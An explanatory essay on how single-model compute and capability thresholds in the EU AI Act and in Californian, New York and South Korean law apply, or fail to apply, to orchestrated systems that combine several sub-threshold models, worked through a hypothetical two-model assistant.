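# Evaluating orchestrated multi-model AI systems against thresholds written for single models

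## What is a single-model threshold, and what is an orchestrated system?

Regulators and AI companies use thresholds to decide which AI models need extra care. A threshold is a set level of some measured quantity, and a developer whose model exceeds it takes on further duties, such as notifying an authority or testing for dangerous abilities before release. Most existing thresholds apply to one model at a time. Many AI products, however, run several models together, using software to divide the work and combine the results. Such a product can perform better than any model inside it, so it may exceed a threshold that none of its models exceeds individually. How much this matters depends on what is meant by terms that people in the field use loosely, including "model" and "system".

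### Models and systems

A model is a trained set of weights, the numbers (often many billions) that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. An AI system is one or more models together with the software, tools and interface that make them usable. For example, ChatGPT is a system that ran on the model GPT-3.5 in early 2023.

Legal and technical texts define "AI model" and "AI system" in many ways. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and manually reviewed regulatory and standards documents. They found 43 definitions of "AI model" and 83 of "AI system". They propose defining a model as trained parameters and the architecture needed to apply them, and a system as one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects the parts. By these definitions, the standing instructions that a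 company places before every conversation and a database that the product searches for documents are part of the system. A small trained adapter is part of the model it is attached to, since it adjusts that model's parameters and does nothing on its own. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) draw nearly the same line, counting weights and source code as the model and everything beyond them, such as "calls to other models", as the system.

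The distinction between models and systems matters legally under the European Union's AI Act. The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" (roughly, a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks), but not "AI model" on its own (European Commission, *Article 3*). The drafting history partly explains this. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, drafters built the Act around systems and their providers, then added a parallel regime for models when ChatGPT and similar products appeared during the negotiations. That later regime introduced the compute threshold, which applies to models.

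### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a rule applies or a presumption arises. The AI Act sets this threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the text as it stood in July 2026. Under that text, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and is classified as posing systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also classify a model with less training compute the same way if it finds the model's capabilities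 or impact equivalent.

Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full rated speed. At that rate, about 53,000 A100s would take a week to perform 10^25 FLOP.

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, such as a benchmark score or the completion of some dangerous task, at which extra duties or limits on release apply. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which paired specific model capabilities with specific safety measures. They consider capability a better proxy for risk than compute is, and easier to evaluate than risk itself. Capability is still hard to measure because a poor prompt or a missing tool can hide an ability, so evaluators try to bring out the most a model can do, a process called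 elicitation. A model that stays below a threshold of any kind when assessed alone is sub-threshold.

Legislators use thresholds to assign duties. The EU has a compute threshold, and the United States briefly had one too. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump later revoked it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that California's legislature passed another compute threshold in Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed.

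Developers use capability thresholds to decide on safeguards. Koessler and colleagues note that 16 companies committed at the 2024 Seoul summit to set thresholds for severe risks posed by "a model or system". That wording is broad enough to include combinations of models.

Advocates of tiered openness would also use thresholds to decide which models' weights a developer may publish. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. It therefore cannot undo a release that a threshold wrongly allowed.

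### Why training compute is the first filter

Regulators care about what a model can do, but the case for starting with a count of arithmetic operations is largely practical.

More training compute tends to produce a more capable model. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, which is the error in its predictions, and lower loss tends to go with better results on real tasks. A developer can also estimate the figure before training starts. For language models a standard approximation is

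training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (weights) and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. No capability test can give a result at that stage, because there is no model to test. And outsiders can check the number afterwards: a company that rents out chips can see how much computation a customer used without seeing the training data or the model's design.

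Another attraction of a high compute threshold is that it exempts small firms and universities, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million, assuming a rental price they call rather optimistic. The European Commission puts the cost of such a run in the tens of millions.

Training compute is a good guide to which single models lead the field, but a much poorer guide to how capable a smaller model is. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models. With developer and release period held constant, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a score of 50% to about 69%. Compute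 accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but explained only 32% of the variation across all 809 models. Even among models from the same developer, and after adjusting for release date, the 90th-percentile model turned compute into benchmark performance 41 times as efficiently as the 10th-percentile one. The data stop in March 2025 and MMLU-Pro is only one test, but the results matter for multi-model products because sub-threshold components are mostly smaller models, whose capability is harder to predict from compute.

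The link between pre-training compute and capability may also be weakening. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, report that it has weakened as developers get more from computation at the time of use and from data that other models generate. They still consider training compute the best available proxy before deployment, and recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. Heim and Koessler note that compute correlates imperfectly with loss, as does loss with capability and capability with risk. They therefore think a compute threshold should decide which models get a closer look, and capability tests should generally determine the safeguards.

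They describe training compute as hard to circumvent because a developer who cuts it while using the same algorithms ends up with a less capable model. That is plausible for a single model, but it does not settle what happens when someone trains two smaller models and runs them together.

### One request through an orchestrated system

An orchestrated system is an AI system in which software or a model divides work among several models, called components, and combines their outputs. Computer scientists more often use the term "compound AI systems", which *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), a survey of such systems, traces to a blog post from Berkeley's AI research group. That term is broader because it also covers one model with a search engine attached. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes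 the control logic central to these systems, which determines which component processes an input, what context that component receives, and how the intermediate results fit together.

Suppose a chemist uploads a spreadsheet of laboratory results and asks for a program that computes the yield of each reaction and flags implausible ones. The request goes first to the coordinator, the component or program that assigns the work. The coordinator sends the column headings to a model that is strong in chemistry, with a question about how to calculate yield from those quantities and what range to expect. It then puts the resulting formula and range into a prompt instructing a second model, which is strong in programming, to write three versions of the program. A tool, in this case a sealed environment for running code, runs each version on the spreadsheet. Two crash or return yields above 100%. The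 selector, which picks one answer from several candidates and may be a model or a simple test, keeps the third. The coordinator adds a short explanation and sends the chemist a single reply.

Real systems vary a good deal around this pattern. A coordinator that only chooses one model per request is a router. Some systems have no division of labour and instead run many copies of one model with different prompts, then aggregate their outputs. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) studies this common practice.

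Engineers call the software around a model (prompts, tools, memory and the loop that runs them) a harness or scaffold. A configuration is the full specification of components, roles, harness, tools and computing budget. Even a fairly basic system can have hundreds of possible configurations. *Compass* (2026) counts the options for a pipeline that looks up documents and then answers a question. Six choices of answering model, five settings for how many documents to fetch, four models for ranking them and four settings for how many to keep give 6 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 480 configurations.

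An orchestrated system combines its component models at the time of use. This leaves their weights unchanged and adds to inference compute (the operations used to run a trained model), but not to training compute. Merging, by contrast, averages or otherwise blends the weights of two models with the same architecture to produce a single new model with its own weights.

Mixture-of-experts is an architecture for a single model, although the name suggests several. The model's network contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and a trained routing mechanism that activates a few of them for each token. Sun and colleagues count this as one model because the experts and the routing mechanism produce one inference together and no expert is designed to work separately. By the same test, the chemist's system contains at least two models, since the chemistry model and the programming model can each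 answer questions alone.

### The two-model assistant

In a hypothetical case, two developers release open-weight models A and B, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 60% of the AI Act's threshold. A third party downloads both and joins them with a coordinator, a model of 8 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training the coordinator took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twelfth of what A or B took.

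In an invented example, a capability test has two equal halves, one of programming tasks and one of chemistry questions, and the capability threshold is an average score of 70.

| Component | Training compute (FLOP) | Programming half | Chemistry half | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 6 × 10^24 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Model B | 6 × 10^24 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Coordinator | 4.8 × 10^23 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

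A and B each fall below both thresholds. If these were the only rules, both developers could publish their weights with no extra duties, and neither would need to know about the other's model. The coordinator's training compute is far too small to trigger scrutiny.

The assistant has no single set of weights to measure and no training run of its own apart from the coordinator's. Its three components' training runs add up to 1.248 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter above the AI Act's threshold, though whether the law adds them together is a separate question. The assistant might also score above 70 if the coordinator sends enough questions to the model that is good at them. An evaluator who tests the components one by one will clear all three without testing the assistant that people use.

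## How do compute thresholds count a system made of several models?

Compute thresholds almost always count one model at a time. Under EU guidance, a developer who merges the weights of two models into a new model must add their training compute together, but not if the models stay separate and a coordinator passes work between them. Models A and B of the two-model assistant each used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Merging them would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. American legislators chose a threshold ten times as high and gave developers fewer instructions about what compute to add.

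### What providers add up under the EU rule

The 10^25 FLOP presumption in Article 51(2) of the AI Act depends on the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model, so a provider has to count more than the main training run. Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the count includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training (the long first run on a large body of data), fine-tuning (shorter training afterwards) and synthetic data generation (using a model to produce training material).

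The recital leaves many cases open. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) deal with some of them in Annex A.1. The general rule there is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and in particular any that directly updated its parameters. Providers should include:

- the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not public, including the samples they threw away (if a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, all 100 count);
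- the training compute of any models whose weights they merged or averaged to make the new one;
- the training compute behind any existing weights they built in, for example by starting a new training run from them.

They may leave out:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- tests and other diagnostic work that do not improve the model;
- research that helped only through what people learned from it, such as failed experiments;
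- the training of a parent model used in distillation, a technique in which one model learns to imitate another;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during training;
- the repetition of intermediate calculations to save memory.

Developers generally have to count another model's training compute if they copy its weights, but not if they copy only its behaviour. This difference largely determines how compute thresholds apply to multi-model systems.

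Providers make their first estimate of compute before pre-training begins. If it exceeds the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks; otherwise, they must track the total throughout the model's life. They may estimate compute from chip usage or from the model's size and data, and the Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure.

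The guidelines are not law, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appear to be current. Their official page showed no revision at the start of May 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July, dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but these are probably errors, since the rules it describes match the 2025 text. It also covers the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act and lists no change to the compute threshold. The annex could still change fairly easily, since the Commission has reserved the right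 to amend or withdraw the guidelines and notes that the list of exclusions may change with the technology.

### Merging A and B

If A and B have the same architecture, a third party can average their weights into one new model. Both training runs then count:

6 × 10^24 + 6 × 10^24 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The averaging itself adds a negligible amount. The merged model is 20% above the threshold, so the presumption applies to it.

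That 20% is smaller than the permitted error. A third party who had to estimate A's and B's training compute could report 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, and the true figure would still lie within 30% of the reported figure. This works only for someone who does not know the real figures, because the estimate has to reflect the provider's best judgement.

The sum also depends on where A and B came from. Averaging the weights of two models trained separately from scratch usually gives poor results, so people mostly merge models that share a base model. Suppose A and B share a base that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each then received another 1 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Adding the two models' totals still gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but this counts the base twice. All the training together took only 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Annex A.1 has no example with a shared base, but the general rule is to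 count the compute that contributed to the model. Counting the base once therefore seems the better reading, and it keeps the merged model below the threshold.

It is also unclear who would have to notify the European Commission. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the result only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For A, a third is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The third party has used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, well above that level, if B's training counts as part of the modification, but almost none if only the averaging counts.

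The guidelines do not say how the one-third test applies to a merger. Annex A.1 includes the compute behind merged weights in cumulative training compute, the measure for systemic risk. For other models, it counts only compute that directly updated the parameters. On the less demanding reading, a model could exceed 10^25 FLOP without any company clearly having to report it, because A's and B's developers each trained a smaller model and the third party trained nothing. The Commission could avoid that outcome by relying on the broader test of significant change.

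Crossing the threshold by merging is weak evidence that the new model is much more capable. Mertens and colleagues' estimates imply that doubling a single model's training compute would raise a benchmark score from 50% to about 56%. Averaging two finished models is a different operation and may not produce even that gain.

### Running A and B side by side

In the two-model assistant, A and B keep their own weights. Annex A.1 covers the compute of a model, and none of the assistant's three models exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The presumption does not depend on their total of 1.248 × 10^25 FLOP.

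All three models do exceed the much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP of training compute, above which the Commission generally regards a model that generates language as general-purpose. Providers of such models have lighter duties, including technical documentation and a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source releases. These duties also apply to each model separately.

The Commission's guidance on models inside systems fits this reading. It does not treat the assembled system as another model with its own compute total. Under recital 97, the rules for models continue to apply after a company builds a model into a system. The company that supplied the model normally remains its provider, and the company that assembles the product may be the provider of the system.

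The instruction to count compute when a developer creates a model by "integrating pre-existing model weights" gives only weak support for adding together the compute of an assistant's components when they remain separate. The assistant does integrate A's weights and B's in a loose sense, but the instruction applies only where someone has created a model. The Commission's example is weight initialisation, which means starting a new model from old weights.

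There is a better argument when one company trained all the parts. The European Commission takes a broad view of what a "model" is. Anything the same provider develops from one large pre-training run belongs to the same model "rather than giving rise to new models". Suppose a company pre-trains a base with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, then gives one copy another 4 × 10^24 of training in programming and a second copy 4 × 10^24 in chemistry. Counted separately, each specialist took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and is below the threshold. If both belong to one model, its cumulative compute is

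5 × 10^24 + 4 × 10^24 + 4 × 10^24 = 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

and the company has to notify. The Commission does not give an example with parallel branches, and much of its explanation concerns successive stages of development, so the company could reasonably contest this. The argument cannot reach A and B in the original example, because two developers trained them in separate pre-training runs.

A technical choice that users may never notice can also change the count. If the third party uses A's and B's weights as the two experts in a mixture-of-experts network, this looks much more like creating a model from existing weights, so both training runs would probably count, giving at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If an outside program instead chooses between A and B for each request, the highest count remains 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

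The Commission takes another approach in its rules for systems. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk uses treat several linked AI systems as one when their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. This stops companies from avoiding the rules by splitting up a product, and Annex A.1 has no equivalent provision.

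Counting each model separately has a practical advantage. Recital 112 assumes that a developer plans its compute in advance and so can tell before training ends whether it will pass the threshold. A's developer can do this for A, but it cannot know which other models people will later run beside it. If the law added the models' compute together, A's status could change every time someone built a new product with it.

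### When the coordinator learns from A and B

The two-model assistant becomes harder to classify if the third party trains the coordinator on material that A and B generated. The compute used to generate that material may count towards the coordinator's total, even though the compute used to train A and B does not.

The compute used to generate text can be estimated from the formula 6 × N × D. About 2 of the 6 operations per parameter and token come from the forward pass, which produces the model's output, and about 4 come from the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights during training. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so if A and B have 100 billion parameters each, either one uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to generate a token. Training the coordinator on 10 trillion tokens still takes 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, regardless of how those tokens were produced.

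| Source of the coordinator's 10 trillion training tokens | Generation compute that counts (FLOP) | Coordinator's cumulative total (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People wrote them | 0 | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| A and B generated 10 trillion tokens, and the third party used them all privately | 2 × 10^24 | 2.48 × 10^24 |
| A and B generated 50 trillion tokens, and the third party privately used the best 10 trillion | 1 × 10^25 | 1.048 × 10^25 |
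| A and B generated 50 trillion tokens, and the third party published them all before using the best 10 trillion | 0 | 4.8 × 10^23 |

An 8-billion-parameter coordinator trained on 50 trillion private synthetic tokens exceeds the EU threshold. If the third party publishes the data instead, the coordinator's counted compute falls by a factor of about 22, although its weights may be the same. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. That reason is sensible when a developer collected the text from the internet, but less persuasive when the developer generated the text and then posted it.

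The high total is possible but unlikely. Generating 50 trillion tokens would take more compute than training either A or B did. Someone who only wanted to teach the coordinator which model to call could generate far fewer tokens. Five billion would add 10^21 FLOP, about 0.2% of the coordinator's own training compute.

Leaving out the parents' training matters much more. If A's and B's training runs counted whenever another model learned from their outputs, the total for the coordinator that used 10 trillion private tokens would be 1.448 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. Its total is 2.48 × 10^24 FLOP under the exclusion for distillation parents.

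The third party might also train the coordinator by trial and error, letting it send tasks to A and B and rewarding it when the final answer is right. The annex has no example of this. The answers from A and B are not obviously synthetic data, and the exclusion for auxiliary models covers the compute used to train them, not to run them. Under the general rule, the forward passes by A and B probably count because they help improve the coordinator. The amount would usually be small. For example, ten million practice tasks at 20,000 tokens each would add 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of the coordinator's original training compute.

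Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, warned that developers could use techniques like distillation to stay below compute thresholds. They also noted that the AI Act did not make clear whether reusing a model counts when the starting model is itself below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines have since answered part of that question by counting the compute used to train inherited weights and excluding the compute used to train a distillation parent. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that regulators allow for up to about a tenfold reduction in training compute when one model learns from another. For a coordinator trained from public data, this adjustment would raise the effective total from 4.8 × 10^23 to at most 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still under half the threshold. They left corrections for scaffolding and for choosing among several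 solutions, both common in orchestrated systems, to further research.

Even if the coordinator's total exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the presumption would apply to the coordinator, not the assistant. The coordinator's provider could try to rebut it by showing that an 8-billion-parameter model is far less capable than the most advanced models, and benchmark results for the coordinator alone would probably support that. However, the European Commission strongly advises providers who make this argument to describe the model's expected tool use. If A and B count as tools, this description could bring their contribution into the assessment, but the guidelines do not address the point.

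### The American thresholds at 10^26

It takes seventeen models like A to pass a threshold of 10^26 operations, for a total of 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP. Whether to add the models' compute together is a more practical question for a large company that combines two models of 6 × 10^25 FLOP each, because their total is 1.2 × 10^26.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 did not call for adding up compute across models. Its reporting duties applied to "any model" above a threshold of 10^26 operations until the Secretary of Commerce defined more detailed conditions. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the order left it unclear whether even a model's fine-tuning counted. The threshold was also well above the compute used to train models at the time. They found that no known model had passed it at the end of 2024, while around 20 appeared to have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25.

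California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 came closer to covering combinations. It defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. It also defined "covered model derivatives" to include copies of a covered model with smaller changes and a copy "that has been combined with other software".

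This last clause would have applied to an orchestrated system only if the system contained a copy of a covered model. If A had been a covered model, a copy of A working with B and a coordinator would have been a derivative. But A and B are both far below 10^26, so the two-model assistant contains no copy of a covered model. The same would be true of a hundred such models running together.

An earlier draft of the bill, from May 2024, also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This broader test could have covered newer models that used compute more efficiently, but it still depended on the training of one model. In his veto message, Governor Newsom questioned whether to base regulation on cost and computation or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these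 factors".

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, keeps the 10^26 threshold. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than that amount of compute (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The law is clearer about fine-tuning than the executive order, but it covers the development of a single model and has no specific rules for merged weights, synthetic data or distillation.

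The law defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Many laws would call that an AI system, and the definition fits the whole assistant about as well as it fits A. If the whole assistant is a model, one could argue that its training compute includes the compute used to train all its parts.

The definition of a frontier developer makes this argument hard to use against a third party. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, the required amount of compute to do so. Someone who downloads seventeen models like A and connects them has not trained any of them. The argument is stronger against a company that trained every component itself and sells two models of 6 × 10^25 operations each as one product. But the legislature's account of what compute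 to include describes training and modifying a single model, so a court would have to read it broadly to add the two models' compute together.

SB 53 refers to combinations elsewhere, but each one includes a frontier model. For example, a developer "deploys" a frontier model by making it available to a third party for combination with other software. The legislature did find that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

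SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Any change needs the legislature's approval, according to *California's SB 53*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Both considerations make it harder to justify adding up the compute of models that different companies trained.

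New York's RAISE Act also used a compute threshold. Before the state amended it, the bill applied only to large developers, which the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison with SB 53 describes as those spending at least $100 million on compute. A spending test like this can add up several training runs by one company, but it is no better at detecting a combination of cheap models from different companies. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, training A would cost about $4 million.

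### South Korea's wording

Unlike these laws, South Korea's AI Basic Act, promulgated in January 2025, applies its safety duties to any AI "system" whose cumulative training compute reaches a level that the government sets by decree. On its face, this gives more support for adding up components, because the assistant is one system and its training compute could include that of A, B and the coordinator. But legislators often use "system" for what engineers would call a model, and California did the reverse, using "model" for a system. A regulator could therefore read the Korean wording as covering a single trained model, in which case A and B would again count separately.

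## Does any other legal rule reach the assembled system?

Some EU rules apply to the two-model assistant even though no model in it exceeds the compute threshold. The European Commission can place a model under the stricter duties even if its training compute is below the threshold, and a company that changes someone else's model can take on duties for the changed version. Both rules concern individual models. The AI Act's rules for AI systems cover the whole assistant, but how strict they are depends mainly on what people use it for, not on how capable it is.

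### Could the whole assistant count as one model?

Suppose the third party sells the assistant under one brand name, through one chat window, and advertises it as a model. Customers cannot tell that A, B and a coordinator are behind it. If the law accepted that description, the assistant's capability would count as a single model's, and the rules for powerful models could apply to it.

Sun and colleagues point out that providers often sell a model together with safety filters and standing instructions and call the whole package a "model". OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but "system cards" from GPT-4 onwards, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still calls its document for Gemini 3 Pro a model card, although it describes filters that belong to the product. Sun and colleagues argue that bundling a model with other components does not change the model,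 because they want to stop companies from using bundling to escape their duties for it. By the same reasoning, selling three models under one brand name does not make them a single model.

The assistant contains three models under the test that Sun and colleagues apply to mixture-of-experts networks, because the coordinator, like A and B, can answer questions alone, though less well than they can. Strictly, the test is whether trained parts can perform "that inference" on their own.

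The words "that inference" are somewhat ambiguous. The chemist in the earlier example received a program that drew on one model's chemistry and another's coding, and perhaps neither model could have written it alone. If the inference is the finished reply, the whole assistant passes the test and counts as one model. But almost any product that needs two models would then count as one model too, whereas Sun and colleagues classify AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal, as systems even when they contain several models. Treating each component's output as a separate inference fits their other conclusions better.

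The answer could change if the third party joined the models more tightly. It might train a small network that takes A's and B's internal calculations as input, instead of their text, and combines them into one output. That network would be useless without A and B, much like the small adapters that Sun and colleagues count as part of a model. The case for treating the system as a single model would then be much stronger, even though A and B would still work separately.

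The EU's own texts also suggest that the ordinary assistant is an AI system. Recital 97 of the Act explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system, and the assistant has a user interface. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) quotes a Commission FAQ stating that an agent "will contain at least a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model" and is likewise a system because it usually has an interface.

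A court might still decide otherwise, since Sun and colleagues' definitions are an academic proposal and the Act does not define "AI model". But extending the term to the assembled system would have odd results. For example, the provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, and a third party that only downloaded A and B may know little about the data used to train them. Sun and colleagues recommend that legislators who find a technical term too narrow extend the law explicitly rather than change the term's meaning.

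### Designating a model below the threshold

The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The Commission's general FAQ, which dates from the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models, gives the number of users, scalability and access to tools as examples. It also says that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". The Commission has therefore recognised that the software around a modest model can make it dangerous. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office went further in its later FAQ on agents, confirming that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive for designation.

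Even so, the Commission designates a model, so if it were worried about the two-model assistant, it would have to designate one or both of the models inside it. The duties fall on a designated model's provider from the moment the provider learns of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, if it has new reasons.

Designating A would put the duties on a developer that may never have heard of the assistant. That developer would have to assess and reduce risks that partly depend on B, and it could not recall the copies of A that people had already downloaded. Anyone could also build a similar assistant with a different programming model.

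The coordinator is a more promising model to designate. If the third party trained it, the duties would fall on the company that built the assistant. If A and B count as its tools, which the Commission has left open, assessing the coordinator with its tools would come close to assessing the whole assistant. But the Commission would have to find that the coordinator has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which is hard to show for an 8-billion-parameter model unless A and B's work is counted as part of the coordinator's. If the third party replaced the coordinator with hand-written software, there would be no coordinator model to designate.

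A model must also count as general-purpose before it can be designated, which matters for specialist components. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a family of models that design proteins. The smallest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about ten times the level at which the Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose. But the Commission's criterion also requires that the model generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3 works with protein sequences, structures and functions, and takes no human language as input.

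Annex XIII lists biological sequences as an example of a relevant type of input or output, so legislators apparently expected designation to cover some biological models. But a model that handles only biological sequences may not count as general-purpose, which designation requires. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. The Commission could change this by reading "general-purpose" more broadly or revising its guidelines. Legislators could also amend the Act to let the Commission designate models that are not general-purpose.

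In an orchestrated system, a language model can make such a specialist model much easier to use. If B were a protein-design model, the coordinator could turn a request in plain English into the inputs B needs and explain the results. Qureshi and colleagues mention a related danger, that language models with their safeguards removed could supply much of the knowledge that novices lack. The Commission could designate A or the coordinator in this system, but probably not B, which has the specialist ability. Qureshi and colleagues judged ESM3's dangers subjectively from its documentation and ran no experiments, but the legal problem would be the same for any highly capable model that does not use language.

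### Using a model is not modifying it

The third party might take on duties for A or B by modifying them. Under the Commission's one-third test, it would have to use more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train A further. Ordinary use does not count, even if A generates more than 10 trillion tokens for the assistant's customers, which would exceed the same amount of compute at the earlier estimate of 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

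The wording of the European Commission's guidelines makes it difficult to argue that connecting A to B, which is good at chemistry, changes A's capabilities under the broader test of significant change. The guidelines describe a company modifying a model "with or without integrating it into an AI system", which treats modification and integration as separate acts. Connecting A to B is integration, and it leaves A's weights unchanged.

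Light fine-tuning would not change the outcome either. Suppose the third party trains A on a billion tokens so that it follows the coordinator's instructions more reliably. This takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.01% of A's original training compute. If the third party could neither find nor estimate A's training compute, the Commission would instead apply a fixed level of a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22), which is still 55 times the compute used for the fine-tuning. A company that did exceed the level would have to document its modification and the data it used, but a regulator would learn little from this about how A behaves alongside B.

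The Commission's reason for the one-third rule would also apply to assemblies. When someone substantially retrains a model that already poses systemic risk, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how the risk will change, so the modifier should assess it. A's developer is no better placed to foresee what happens when someone combines A with B. Yet the rule gives no responsibility to the person who combines them. Nannini and colleagues note that critics have called the one-third level both over- and under-inclusive.

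In one case, an integrator becomes a model's provider without training anything. If A's developer clearly and unequivocally excludes A from the EU market, and the integrator builds A into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission considers the integrator to be A's provider. If B's developer also excluded B, the integrator would be the provider of both and have the duties of a general-purpose model provider for each, but A and B would still be two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each.

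### What the assembler owes for the system

Nannini and colleagues describe an agent built on another company's model as two regulatory objects, the model and the system, each with its own duties. The two-model assistant is therefore four such objects, three models and one system. The third party is the system's provider, and it has some duties no matter what the assistant does. It must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, and it must mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form. It must not sell a system that harmfully manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, a prohibition that the AI Office considers particularly relevant to agents.

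Far more demanding duties apply if the assistant is "high-risk". A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, certain regulated products such as medical devices, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors that arise inside it or from its interaction with people and other systems. This covers errors between components, such as the coordinator misreading B's formula and passing a wrong version to A.

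Architecture has almost no effect on this classification. Nannini and colleagues compare two agents that can run on the same technology. One screens job applications and is high-risk, while the other summarises meeting notes and is usually subject only to transparency duties.

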